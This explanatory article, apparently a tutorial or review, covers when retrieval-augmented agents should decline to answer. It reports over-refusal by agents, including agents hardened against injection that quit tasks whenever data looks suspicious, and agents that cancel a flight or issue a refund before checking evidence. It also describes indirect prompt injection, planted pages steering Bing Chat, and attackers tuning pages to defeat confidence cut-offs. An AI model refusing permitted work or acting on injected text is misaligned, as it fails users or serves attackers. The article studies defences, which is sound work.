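# When retrieval-augmented agents should decline to answer: weak evidence and injected instructions

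## How a retrieval-augmented agent answers, and what can be wrong with its evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches text relevant to a question and gives both to a language model, which writes its answer from that text. Companies use RAG where the facts are private, recent or too specialised for the model to have learned them in training, such as a shop's terms of sale or a hospital's guidelines. A retrieval-augmented agent chooses for itself what to search for, reads the results and may search again. It may also use tools to act, for instance by sending an email or issuing a refund.

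The text an agent retrieves may lack the answer, state a false one, or contain instructions that someone planted to redirect the agent. In these cases, it is sometimes best for the agent to abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer or cannot be trusted. Over-refusal is the mistake of declining a question when the available evidence was good enough to answer it.

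### From question to answer

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent, and a customer asks how long she has to return a product. The shop's policy page gives 30 days from delivery. The agent can give her that answer from the page only if the page makes it through several processing steps. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) reproduced these steps in a test system modelled on those used in industry.

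Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an index stores the lists. The embedding model converts the customer's question the same way, and the retriever returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. A reranker, a separate language model, compares these candidates with the question and reorders them. Only the top few go to the generator, the model that writes the reply.

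Any of these steps can keep the 30 days out of the answer. In one case that Leung and colleagues document, the chunking step cut off the sentence naming a company's new online booking platform, and the system replied that its sources did not specify the platform, even though the collection did. Retrieval can also return chunks that match the question's keywords but don't answer it, and a reranker can push the right chunk below the cut-off. The generator can also introduce errors. In one example, it was asked how much a company raised in December 2018 and given text about 2018 that did not mention fundraising. It replied that the company had raised no funds. Similarly, the shop's agent might find no returns page and tell the customer that the shop does not take returns.

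Leung and colleagues cover only the errors a pipeline makes when its documents are sound. They leave out adversarial inputs and faults in the documents themselves, which an agent can also encounter.

### What changes when the agent keeps searching

A basic RAG system retrieves once and then writes. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG, describe the agent as a loop instead. The agent has a working memory M, which at the start holds only the user's question. At each step t the model picks an action from a policy π(aₜ | Mₜ), meaning that the choice depends on everything in memory so far. It can retrieve, reason, call a tool or stop. If it retrieves, the text that comes back, oₜ, joins the memory:

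Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

The loop runs until the model picks "stop" or reaches a fixed step limit. The model then writes its answer from the whole memory. Real systems also summarise and prune the memory.

If the agent's first search returns only delivery times, the loop lets it reword the query and look for "refunds" or "terms of sale". But a bad page can also do more damage than in a single pass, because the update rule adds each retrieved text to what the next action depends on. A false refund period or a planted instruction retrieved at step two can influence later searches and tool calls. The rule doesn't check whether oₜ is true or who wrote it.

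More searching does not reliably make a model better at declining, either. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of abstention across 40 configurations, found a mean rate of correct abstention of 17.1% without retrieval, 56.4% with a single search and 46.4% with repeated search. The drop from single to repeated search was statistically significant in 30 of the 40 configurations. In one example, a model rightly declined after one search, then searched further, found a passage about Magma Cubes (a creature in the game Minecraft) and used it to answer a question about something else. The comparison does not separate the effects of the extra queries, the extra text and the self-assessment prompt, so it is a reason for caution about this way of building the search loop but does not show that repeated search makes abstention worse in general.

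Earlier turns in the conversation also affect whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how models responded when the conversation already contained a confident statement from the assistant. With neutral evidence, that statement lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma but only 6.7 points for gpt-oss. An insistent user instead raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points. However, the insistent wording also asked the model to confirm a claim, which by itself makes "I can't confirm that" a natural reply, so pressure may explain little of the rise.

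### One stream of text for documents and instructions

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. The shop's instructions to its agent, the customer's question, the retrieved pages and the agent's own notes all enter that sequence. Format tokens mark where each role's text begins and ends. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Stream LLMs* that even advanced coding agents still work this way, using a message format inherited from early chat models.

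The markers help the model tell the roles apart, but they do not guarantee that it will treat a retrieved document as information rather than as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. If a retrieved page contains a command, the model has to work out from context that the command does not come from anyone it should obey, and sometimes it gets this wrong. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content the agent will read, to make it do something its user did not ask for.

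Older technologies had a similar flaw, and engineers removed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to one in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to it. Engineers fixed this by sending the signals on a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Similarly, a parameterised database query keeps the command separate from the values a user types in, so the database engine can never run a value as a command.

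In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will get an equally clean fix. He writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he describes detection, special training and the marking of data as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible while the two share one representational space without enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it does not establish how often attacks succeed against a well-defended agent, which is what an operator needs to know.

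Researchers have also tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) examined nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for this. None of the remedies it tried, including fine-tuning, separated the two reliably while keeping the model useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture so that data tokens get a rotated version of their usual numerical representation, and its models scored better on separation. Su and colleagues put each role in its own parallel stream and report more robustness to injection. Developers of the large commercial models also rely on priorities. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns every instruction a level of authority and names OpenAI, developers and users among the sources. A stranger's web page is none of these three, but the model still has to recognise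 which words in a single stream came from that page.

Even an agent that never obeyed instructions in a document could still believe false claims in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does, for example through the values it passes to a tool, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. False content and planted commands therefore need separate treatment.

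### Four states of the evidence

The returns question can meet evidence in four states. The customer and her question stay the same throughout.

| State of the evidence | What the search returns | What happens if the agent simply answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and true | The policy page, with its 30 days | The customer gets the right period |
| Missing | Pages on delivery and warranties, and no policy page | The agent guesses, perhaps from what other shops do |
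| Misleading | A well-written page that gives 90 days | The customer may send the product back too late |
| Carrying injected instructions | A page with a passage addressed to AI assistants, asking for something the customer did not request | The agent may answer correctly, carry out the planted request, or do both |

Retrieved text counts as sufficient context if it contains enough information to answer the question, whether or not that information is true. The 90-day page is sufficient by this definition, so an agent that follows an instruction to abstain when the context lacks the answer will still give the page's answer.

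Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built a benchmark around this difference. It tests a model on the same question with supportive passages, with a mix of supportive and irrelevant passages, with passages that lack the answer, and with a misleading passage. Setiawan made the misleading passage by replacing the answer in a correct one with another of the same type, so that a text about the singer Tami Lynn now named Anne Archer and still read smoothly. The other four passages in the set contained no answer, so the model could have caught the error only from outside knowledge. Passages from the open web do sometimes contradict each other, though, and Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of web-retrieved contexts contain conflicting information.

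When a search finds no evidence, the agent cannot tell from the result whether the shop never published a returns policy or the retriever failed to find it. Retrieval failures are common. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites an analysis of TyDi QA, a multilingual question set, in which retrieval misses accounted for 50–74% of the questions annotated as unanswerable. An agent whose first search finds nothing therefore has good reason to search again before it tells the customer that no policy exists.

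Injected instructions can occur alongside any of the other states. The page that addresses AI assistants may also give the correct period of 30 days, the wrong period of 90 days, or no period. It differs from other pages because it tries to direct the agent. If an attacker plants a false period without a command, the result is misleading evidence. A detector, which is a separate classifier or model that screens retrieved text for injected instructions, then has no instruction to find.

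### What the agent can do about it

Declining is only one of the responses open to the support agent, and often not the best one.

- Answer. With the true policy page in hand, it tells the customer 30 days.
- Answer with a warning. If one page gives 30 days and an undated one gives 90, it can report both and say which looks more reliable.
- Search again. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) sets out a rule for when to give up: the agent has used its allotted rounds, key parts of the question still lack support, and new results mostly fail to help.
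- Discard a passage and answer from the rest. This works if the planted text and the returns policy sit in different documents. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes the difficulty when they do not: a screening tool that throws out a whole flagged document throws out the data the agent needed with it. The shop's agent would have exchanged an injected page for a missing one.
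- Decline. A useful decline gives its reason. The system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), designed for tax documents, explains why the evidence falls short and can show the closest passages it found. *PassiveQA* (2026) has the system tell the user whether the topic is absent from its sources altogether, or present without the detail required.
- Stop and ask the user. This helps when the customer holds the missing piece, for instance whether the product is faulty or she has merely changed her mind. In the prompts of *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), by contrast, a model should abstain when the question is clear and it does not know the answer.

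Whether to answer or decline depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with a needless refusal. Once the agent can act, it also depends on timing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "abstention" broadly, to include refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action. It describes agents that cancel a customer's flight, discover that no suitable replacement exists, and only then report the problem, when an honest message no longer helps. A support agent that issues a refund before it has found the returns policy makes the same mistake. The paper does not count halting silently halfway, or acting while expressing doubts, as abstention. Agents can also stop too readily. Help Net Security notes that agents hardened against injection by standard methods can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves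 the customer's task unfinished.

These responses differ from the refusals people usually have in mind when they complain that a chatbot would not help. OpenAI (2025), in its specification of how its models should behave, treats harmful instructions from users or developers as a separate problem. Following them could cause harm, as with a request for advice that helps someone carry out a violent act, and better documents would not change that. The customer's question about returns is harmless in all four states. The agent might decline it on Monday and answer it on Tuesday because the shop restored its policy page in between.

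Injection makes the two easy to confuse because it brings a possibly harmful instruction into a harmless conversation. The agent should disregard the instruction, but it doesn't necessarily need to turn the customer away. If a clean copy of the policy is available, the agent can fully answer her question by ignoring the planted passage and replying "30 days". An evaluation that records only whether the agent "refused" will confuse disregarding the instruction with turning the customer away.

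### Two origins

Research on abstaining when the evidence is inadequate goes back to reading tests. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the accompanying paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most relevant. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that crowdworkers had written to be unanswerable from the paragraph. Each question had to be on topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asked for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentioned but didn't name. The paragraph did name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a system could wrongly give as the answer.

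The best system tested in the SQuAD 2.0 paper scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while humans scored 89.5. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When systems and humans wrongly answered the unanswerable questions, roughly half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the question was designed to invite. Those systems are obsolete, but tests of RAG still use this design, in which the model must notice that the retrieved text does not support an answer. SQuAD 2.0 covered only missing evidence and gave systems no reason to doubt the paragraph itself.

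Research on injection began from the opposite assumption, that the text might be hostile. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually pictured a user typing the attack. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that someone else plants in a document the system is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open, and found that text invisible to the user could steer the model. The possible aims they listed included stealing data, committing fraud, spreading malware, distorting summaries and making the assistant useless, which is a form of denial of service.

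For some time, research on unanswerable questions and research on attacks proceeded largely separately. Studies of unanswerable questions assumed that the documents were not deliberately misleading, while studies of attacks measured how often the attacker got the intended result. Setiawan discusses two studies of poisoned document collections and notes that neither tested whether the affected models could detect the poisoned text and abstain.

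## When declining beats answering in theory

Whether the shop's agent should reply "30 days" or decline depends on how likely the reply is to be right and how much harm a wrong reply would do. A short calculation turns these into a threshold for answering, but the probability is hard to estimate, especially when somebody may have written the retrieved text to mislead the agent.

### The threshold for answering

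Suppose the agent gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses c points for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. If its answer is right with probability p, answering earns it on average

p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above 0, which means when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong returns period does four times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 4 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An agent with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.5 points, so it should decline.

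The rule is much older than language models. Statisticians call it Chow's rule, after papers from 1957 and 1970, and usually write it in terms of losses. An error has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of some fraction d, and a classifier should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses d = 0.2 as an example, which again puts the threshold at 0.8. The two versions agree because declining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 5 points less, a ratio of 0.2. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same formula to test scoring, starting from a confidence target t and setting the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t).

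Declining also has a cost. A customer who gets no answer may have to phone the shop, or may miss the deadline while she waits. If declining costs d points, the agent should answer when p − c(1 − p) is greater than −d, so the threshold falls to

p > (c − d) / (1 + c)

With c = 4 and d = 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) leave out d in *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation*. They treat discarding a correct answer as posing no real risk, reasoning that an empty reply may not influence what the user does. That is reasonable for the trivia questions in their benchmark, but not for a customer who could miss a returns deadline without an answer.

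Both costs vary with the question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule so that each case has its own cost of declining. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and describes a system as badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes rise. The shop might set the threshold at 0.7 for questions about returns periods and at 0.95 for questions about whether a snack contains nuts.

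Putting the threshold in the prompt may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) offers a new method for training models with a confidence target in the prompt. It also describes an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, who reported that their models did not learn to behave differently at different targets. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 80% sure" should therefore test whether changing the number changes what the agent does.

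### Adding trust in the source

An agent that answers from a retrieved passage can be wrong because it misread the passage or because the passage is false. The second risk depends on who wrote the passage. Here, a passage is honest if its author tried to state the truth and nobody has tampered with it, and s is the probability that a passage is honest.

Suppose an honest passage gives the agent a 0.95 chance of a right answer. The missing 0.05 covers misreadings and innocent mistakes. A dishonest passage gives it a 0.10 chance, because the agent sometimes ignores the false claim. These figures are only illustrative. Then

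p = 0.95s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.10 + 0.85s

For p to exceed 0.8, s must exceed 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. The table gives the trust that other penalties would require.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Threshold if declining is free | Threshold if declining costs 0.5 | Trust needed if declining is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
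| 19 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 1.00 |

In the last row, answering is only as good as declining, even if the agent trusts the source completely. To do better, the agent would need a second source or a more reliable way of reading the first.

Adding s to the rule changes how the agent should treat the 90-day page. The page contains an answer, so it is sufficient context, and an agent that checks only for sufficiency will give that answer. If the agent also asks who controls the page, it might put s at 0.6 for an unknown site. That makes p 0.61, so the agent should decline or keep looking. The shop can assign much of this trust in advance because it knows that only its own staff can edit the policy database and that anyone can post in its customer forum.

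### What an injected instruction changes

A planted instruction is evidence about the passage that contains it. Suppose the agent gave a web page a trust of 0.95 before reading it, and that 1% of honest pages and 60% of dishonest ones contain commands addressed to AI systems. Once the agent finds such a command, Bayes' rule gives

s = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 0.24

The chance of a right answer from that page falls from about 0.91 to 0.30, far below the threshold. The agent should discard the page, but before declining to answer, it can apply the same rule to the remaining results. If they include the shop's own policy page, the answer is still "30 days". If only pages about delivery are left, it has no evidence for an answer.

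Discarding a whole page can remove good evidence along with the bad. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tries to avoid this by locating the exact words responsible for a bad output. But the method replays the event after someone has reported a problem, so it helps an operator clean up a collection but does not protect the customer who is asking now.

An attacker who planted one passage may have planted others, which is a good objection to carrying on with the rest if the passages have something in common. Let r be the chance that whoever planted the discovered instruction also controls the page the agent would use instead. If that page had a trust of 0.95, its trust is now 0.95(1 − r), which stays above 0.82 only if r is below about 13%. If the penalty for declining is 0.5, the limit on r rises to about 26%.

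The size of r depends on who can write to each source and what the attacker wants. Someone who can post an instruction in a public forum can also post false claims there, so the instruction is a reason to doubt other posts in that forum. An instruction on a stranger's website is little reason to doubt the shop's policy database, because access to the website does not help anyone get into the database. An attacker who wants the agent to send an email gains nothing from falsifying the returns period, but one who wants to change the agent's answer might well plant several pages that agree.

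Research on attacks is mixed on whether one planted page suggests there are others. Cui and Liu cite attacks that succeed with a single document, so an attacker often doesn't need to plant a second. They also cite benchmarks in which several attackers compete over the same question, where one planted page would suggest that the topic is contested. Neither finding supports declining automatically after any injection, which would also let an attacker stop the agent from answering by planting one page. The agent should lower its trust in sources that share an author, site or upload route with the bad page, then check whether the remaining evidence still meets the threshold for answering.

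### Where the probability comes from

The rule requires a value for p, which the agent isn't given. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, and calls knowing them impossible in practice. The requirement is slightly weaker than this suggests, because the 2020 paper on Chow's rule notes that the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The agent only has to know whether p is above or below 0.8, but that still requires an estimate that rises when the agent is more likely to be right.

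Researchers usually estimate a model's uncertainty from its behaviour. Some methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Predictive entropy, for example, averages how improbable the sampled answers are under the model. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "thirty days" and "one month" do not count as disagreement. Methods for closed models use only the text, sampling several answers and measuring how similar they are.

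In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested whether such methods still work when the prompt includes retrieved text. They used two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama2-chat and Mistral, with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, and sampled ten answers per question. They compared the uncertainty scores with no document, with documents from ordinary retrievers, and with documents chosen to be relevant or irrelevant.

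Adding a document lowered the scores, even if it was irrelevant to the question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Mistral's average predictive entropy was 1.51 without a document, 0.94 with an irrelevant one and 0.51 with a relevant one. One of the similarity measures fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either kind of document. An agent that used this measure to decide when to decline would have treated a page about parcel sizes the same as the returns policy when a customer asked about returns.

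Soudani and colleagues also wrote down five conditions, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a document is added:

- If the answer stays the same and the document supports it, uncertainty should fall.
- If the answer stays the same and the document contradicts it, uncertainty should rise.
- If the answer changes from wrong to right, the new answer should have lower uncertainty than the old one.
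- If the answer changes from right to wrong, the new answer should have higher uncertainty.
- If the answer stays the same and the document is unrelated, uncertainty should hardly move.

No method met all five conditions. The methods mostly satisfied the first and third, which require uncertainty to fall, and mostly failed the second and fourth, which require it to rise. For example, Llama2-chat answered some PopQA questions correctly on its own but incorrectly after retrieval with a standard keyword retriever. Its average semantic entropy on these questions should have risen, but it fell from 4.15 to 3.55, so the model was on average more confident in its wrong answers than it had been in its correct ones.

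Soudani and colleagues improved the uncertainty scores with a correction factor based on how well the document supported the answer, as judged by a separate fact-checking model. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is guesswork. For semantic entropy with Llama2-chat on the Natural Questions dataset, AUROC rose from 67% to 76%. The share of cases meeting the fourth condition rose from 36% to 47%, so the score still moved the wrong way in more than half of them. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers. Before the agent can compare a score with 0.8, someone has to convert it into a probability using questions with known answers.

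The models in this study are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may do better. A more basic limitation, which applies to any model, is that the five conditions assume the document is true. If the agent reads the false 90-day page and answers "90 days", the document supports the answer, so a method that met the first condition perfectly would report less uncertainty about a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' method has a similar problem. It prompts the model to reconsider on the supposition that the retrieved text was poor or badly used, and keeps the answer if it stays the same. A model with no outside knowledge of the shop may repeat the 90 days.

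The value of s therefore has to come from something other than the model's confidence, such as a record of who can edit each source. *Removable Defects* gives a related theoretical reason for a separate check. It cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues showing that the best rule for declining is not a cut-off on the answering model's confidence when that model comes from a restricted class.

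### Guarantees drawn from past questions

Conformal methods can use any confidence score, even a poor one, instead of a true probability. They use past cases to choose a cut-off that limits a particular kind of error.

Suppose the shop collects 99 past questions that its agent would have answered wrongly and records the agent's confidence score on each. It sets the cut-off at the fifth-highest score, and the agent answers only when its score is above the cut-off. Now a new question arrives that the agent would also get wrong. If this question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score is above the cut-off only if it ranks in the top five, so the agent has at most a 5% chance of giving this wrong answer.

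The calculation works for any model and any score. It guarantees that at most 5% of the would-be wrong answers get through, which doesn't mean that 95% of the given answers are right. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each particular customer. It still holds if the score is uninformative, but right answers then pass the cut-off about as rarely as wrong ones, so the agent declines nearly everything.

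The argument depends on the new question being just like the old ones, so that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability. An attacker breaks it by choosing the new case. If the past questions all came with honest pages, the agent's scores on them can't be used to predict how confident it will be after reading a well-written page that gives the wrong answer, 90 days. The attacker can keep revising the page until the agent is confident. The wrong answer then ranks near the top every time, and the 5% limit no longer applies.

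The shop could add known attacks to its past cases. This would restore the guarantee for future attacks drawn from the same mixture, but an attacker who knows about the cut-off has good reason to try something different. Ordinary changes, such as a new retriever or a revised returns policy, can also break exchangeability. Because these changes aren't attempts to defeat the cut-off, the shop can restore exchangeability by using more recent cases.

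### One vote per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents another approach, a defence called RobustRAG. It assumes a limit on how many passages the attacker controls, but nothing about what those passages contain. The model reads each passage separately and either answers from it or says that it does not know. A vote then decides the final answer. Because each passage has its own prompt, a planted instruction can corrupt only the vote from its own passage.

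Suppose the leading answer has A votes, its nearest rival has B, and an attacker replaces k of the passages. In the worst case, all k had voted for the leader and all k replacements vote for the rival. The totals become A − k and B + k. The leader stays ahead if

A − k > B + k, or A − B > 2k

Each replaced passage can narrow the lead by two votes, one taken from the leader and one given to the rival. Suppose the shop's agent reads ten passages, of which seven say 30 days, two say 90 days and one has no answer, so the lead is five. Replacing two passages leaves at worst five votes against four, and "30 days" still wins. Replacing three can leave four against five, which changes the answer to "90 days".

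If an attacker can add votes but not remove them, a lead of more than k is enough. Xiang and colleagues use this smaller margin for their main case, in which injected pages push the lowest-ranked results off the list. They count votes only among the passages certain to remain. In one test, Mistral answered multiple-choice questions about current news using ten passages, one of them injected, and 71% of its answers were provably correct whatever the injected passage contained. When the attacker could replace any one of the ten, the figure fell to 59%.

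The margin of 2k also gives the agent a rule for declining. An attacker may already have altered the passages the agent sees, but at most k of them differ from the clean set, so restoring the originals would reduce the observed lead by at most 2k. If that lead is greater than 2k, the clean passages would have produced the same winner. Otherwise, the agent cannot rule out that the attacker chose the answer, and it should look for more sources or decline.

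The guarantee is only that the attacker has not changed the answer, which can still be wrong. If nine websites copied last year's policy, the vote will be stable but the answer will be out of date. The operator also has to choose k, and should count sources rather than passages when doing so. If one forum supplies four of the ten passages, anyone who controls the forum controls four votes. Cui and Liu warn that voting defences may degrade when the poisoning is dense or strategically written.

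Counting votes is harder when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final reply from the common keywords alone. With Mistral on short-answer news questions, this version got 71% right with no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% of the questions under any attack that controls a single injected passage. Xiang and colleagues also ran two attacks, one with planted instructions and one with planted false claims. The defended system scored 72% against each, while ordinary RAG scored 5% and 16%. Because they tried only two attacks, accuracy against a more determined attacker probably lies between 38% and 72%.

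*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) takes source trust into account when choosing which passages to use. It gets a separate answer from each passage, then uses a natural-language-inference model to mark every pair of answers that contradict each other. It gives the generator the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked passages. In the paper's example with five passages, passages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do 1, 2 and 5. The system keeps 1, 2 and 3 because passage 3 ranks higher than passage 5.

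The generator gets full passages instead of keywords, so it loses less detail. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, an injected instruction in the top-ranked passage cut the accuracy of ordinary RAG from 66.6% to 31.2%. Shen and colleagues' system fell from 66.0% to 59.6%, and only to 65.4% when the instruction was in the lowest-ranked passage. Under their main theorem, the protection becomes more certain as the number of passages grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the inference model rarely misjudges a contradiction. The second condition is more doubtful because the inference model they chose scored about 91% on an ordinary test and 70% on one designed to be difficult.

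The two teams disagree about whether a high search rank is a reason to trust a page. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate rankings and timestamps. Shen and colleagues reply that search companies have spent two decades learning to resist such manipulation, so a high position on a major engine is hard to get. Their argument is plausible for web search, but it does not apply to a shop's internal index, which ranks chunks by how closely they resemble the question. A planted page can resemble the question as closely as the real policy does, so the shop would do better to assign trust in that index by who can edit each source.

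### When only one source has the answer

Voting needs several sources that give the same answer. To survive the replacement of one passage, an answer must lead by at least three votes. Suppose the shop's policy page is the only result that gives the returns period, and the other nine are about delivery and warranties. The correct answer wins by one vote to none, so an agent that requires a three-vote lead will decline even though it has retrieved the correct answer. If three unofficial pages wrongly give 90 days, the vote will choose that answer instead.

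Xiang and colleagues accept this as a basic limit, arguing that a system can answer accurately from the passages alone only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. The limit matters most for the private and specialised facts that companies use RAG to look up, because a company usually has one official page for each policy.

Reading passages separately also fails when the answer is spread across several of them. If one page gives the returns period as 30 days and another gives its start as the delivery date, the customer needs both to work out her deadline. RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages and take one vote per group, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so at least three groups must agree for the answer to survive the loss of one. In one test, grouping by three removed a seven-point drop in ordinary accuracy but weakened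 the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting questions that need several passages into parts and voting on each part, but they leave this to future work.

When a fact has one official source, the agent has to rely on its trust in that source rather than on agreement between sources. If only authorised staff can edit the shop's policy database, the agent might reasonably give the page a trust of 0.98. Under the earlier assumptions, its chance of a right answer is then 0.93, well above the threshold of 0.8, so it should answer. If the same claim appeared only on an unfamiliar website, the agent should trust it less and decline to answer.

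## How abstention and over-refusal are measured

To check whether an agent declines when it should, a tester needs some questions that the documents answer and some that they don't. For the shop's agent, these might be 100 questions about policies the shop has published and 100 about policies it hasn't. Each reply has one of five outcomes, which the table counts for two imaginary agents.

| Question | What the agent did | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
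|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Gave the right answer | 60 | 85 |
| Answerable | Gave a wrong answer | 2 | 10 |
| Answerable | Declined (over-refusal) | 38 | 5 |
| Unanswerable | Declined (correct abstention) | 95 | 60 |
| Unanswerable | Answered when it should have declined | 5 | 40 |

Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. In all, the cautious agent gives 60 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and the bold agent gives 85 right and 50 wrong. Researchers turn these counts into rates.

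| Rate | Calculation | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers given ÷ all questions | 33.5% | 67.5% |
| Selective risk | Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 10.4% | 37.0% |
| Over-refusal rate | Answerable questions declined ÷ answerable questions | 38% | 5% |
| Abstention recall | Unanswerable questions declined ÷ unanswerable questions | 95% | 60% |
| Abstention precision | Unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined | 71% | 92% |

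Papers use different names and formulas for these metrics. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates abstention recall as in the table but calls it the abstention rate. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses "abstention rate" for the share of all questions declined. Its recall formula also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as cases where the model should have declined, which adds them to the denominator. By that formula, the bold agent's recall is 55% instead of 60%. *Know Your Limits* advises against relying on any single metric.

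### The penalty at which the ranking flips

One way to compare the two agents is to apply the earlier scoring rule, in which each wrong answer costs c points. The cautious agent then scores 60 − 7c and the bold one 85 − 50c. With no penalty, the bold agent wins by 85 to 60. With a penalty of 1, the cautious agent wins by 53 to 35. The scores are equal when

60 − 7c = 85 − 50c, so c = 25/43 ≈ 0.58

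The bold agent gives 68 more answers than the cautious one, with 25 more right and 43 more wrong. Right answers make up about 37% of the difference, which matches the 0.37 threshold for answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.58.

The ranking also depends on how many unanswerable questions the tester includes. With only 20, and both agents behaving as before, the cautious agent would give 3 wrong answers and the bold one 18. The ranking would then flip at a penalty of about 1.67. A test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions can therefore favour a cautious agent more than real customers' questions would.

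Reporting results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions can reveal a decline that an overall score would hide. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on a balanced set of 1,188 questions. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Averaged across the two kinds of question, the score rose from about 55% to 58%, so a single overall score would have shown only an improvement.

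### Risk at a given coverage

The cautious and bold agents could be the same model with different confidence cut-offs, in which case comparing their scores would show only the effect of the cut-offs. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

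A risk-coverage curve makes the comparison fairer. The tester sorts a model's answers by confidence, lowers the cut-off step by step and plots selective risk against coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(φ) dφ

where φ is coverage and r(φ) is the selective risk at that coverage. A lower area is better. For a finite test, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage.

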